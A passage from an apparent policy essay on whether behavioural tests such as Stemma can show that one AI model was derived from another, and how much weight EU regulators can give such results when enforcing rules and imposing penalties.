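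The best supporting evidence comes from a test that would fail for a different reason. For example, shared training data can cause a false positive in an agreement test but not in the training-order test, so the training-order test adds more to an agreement test than another comparison of answers would. The regulator should also choose all the tests in advance and report every result. Otherwise it could keep testing until something supports the case it wants to make.

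When a behavioural test is used to corroborate records, a very low p-value may distract from weaknesses in those records. Documents can be enough without any test. Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and used no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

### Sole basis for a penalty

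One can reasonably argue for allowing a penalty on behavioural evidence alone. Otherwise a developer could escape a penalty by deleting its records. Some results are also far stronger than a single Stemma flag. If a suspect model's behaviour reflects the random order of the parent's training data with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, coincidence is not a serious explanation.

A test result that rules out coincidence doesn't establish a breach. The developer might have distilled the parent, or used the same training order for both models, without copying any weights. Even if it copied weights, the regulator still has to show where the training run branched off, how much compute each stage used and which company was responsible. For tests that rely on similarity, the false positive rate is also too uncertain to support a compliance decision, since even Stemma's benchmark has only seven groups of models.

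Zhang and colleagues write that Stemma should not be the sole basis for enforcement and that investigators should consider its scores alongside development records and other technical evidence.

The accused developer also needs a fair chance to repeat the test. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings, give access to the evidence and allow at least 21 days for a reply. That is enough time to rerun Stemma, but not to train a large control model from scratch. The probes needn't become public, because the rules let the provider's outside experts see confidential documents under a duty not to disclose them.

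In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one that appears correct on first examination). A behavioural match could form part of that finding, for example if the suspect model seems to derive from one with a known dangerous flaw. The Commission would still need to check that the suspect model has the flaw, which it can often do by testing for it directly.

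The argument about deleted records is weaker in the EU than it first appears, because the Commission doesn't have to prove derivation to fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model.
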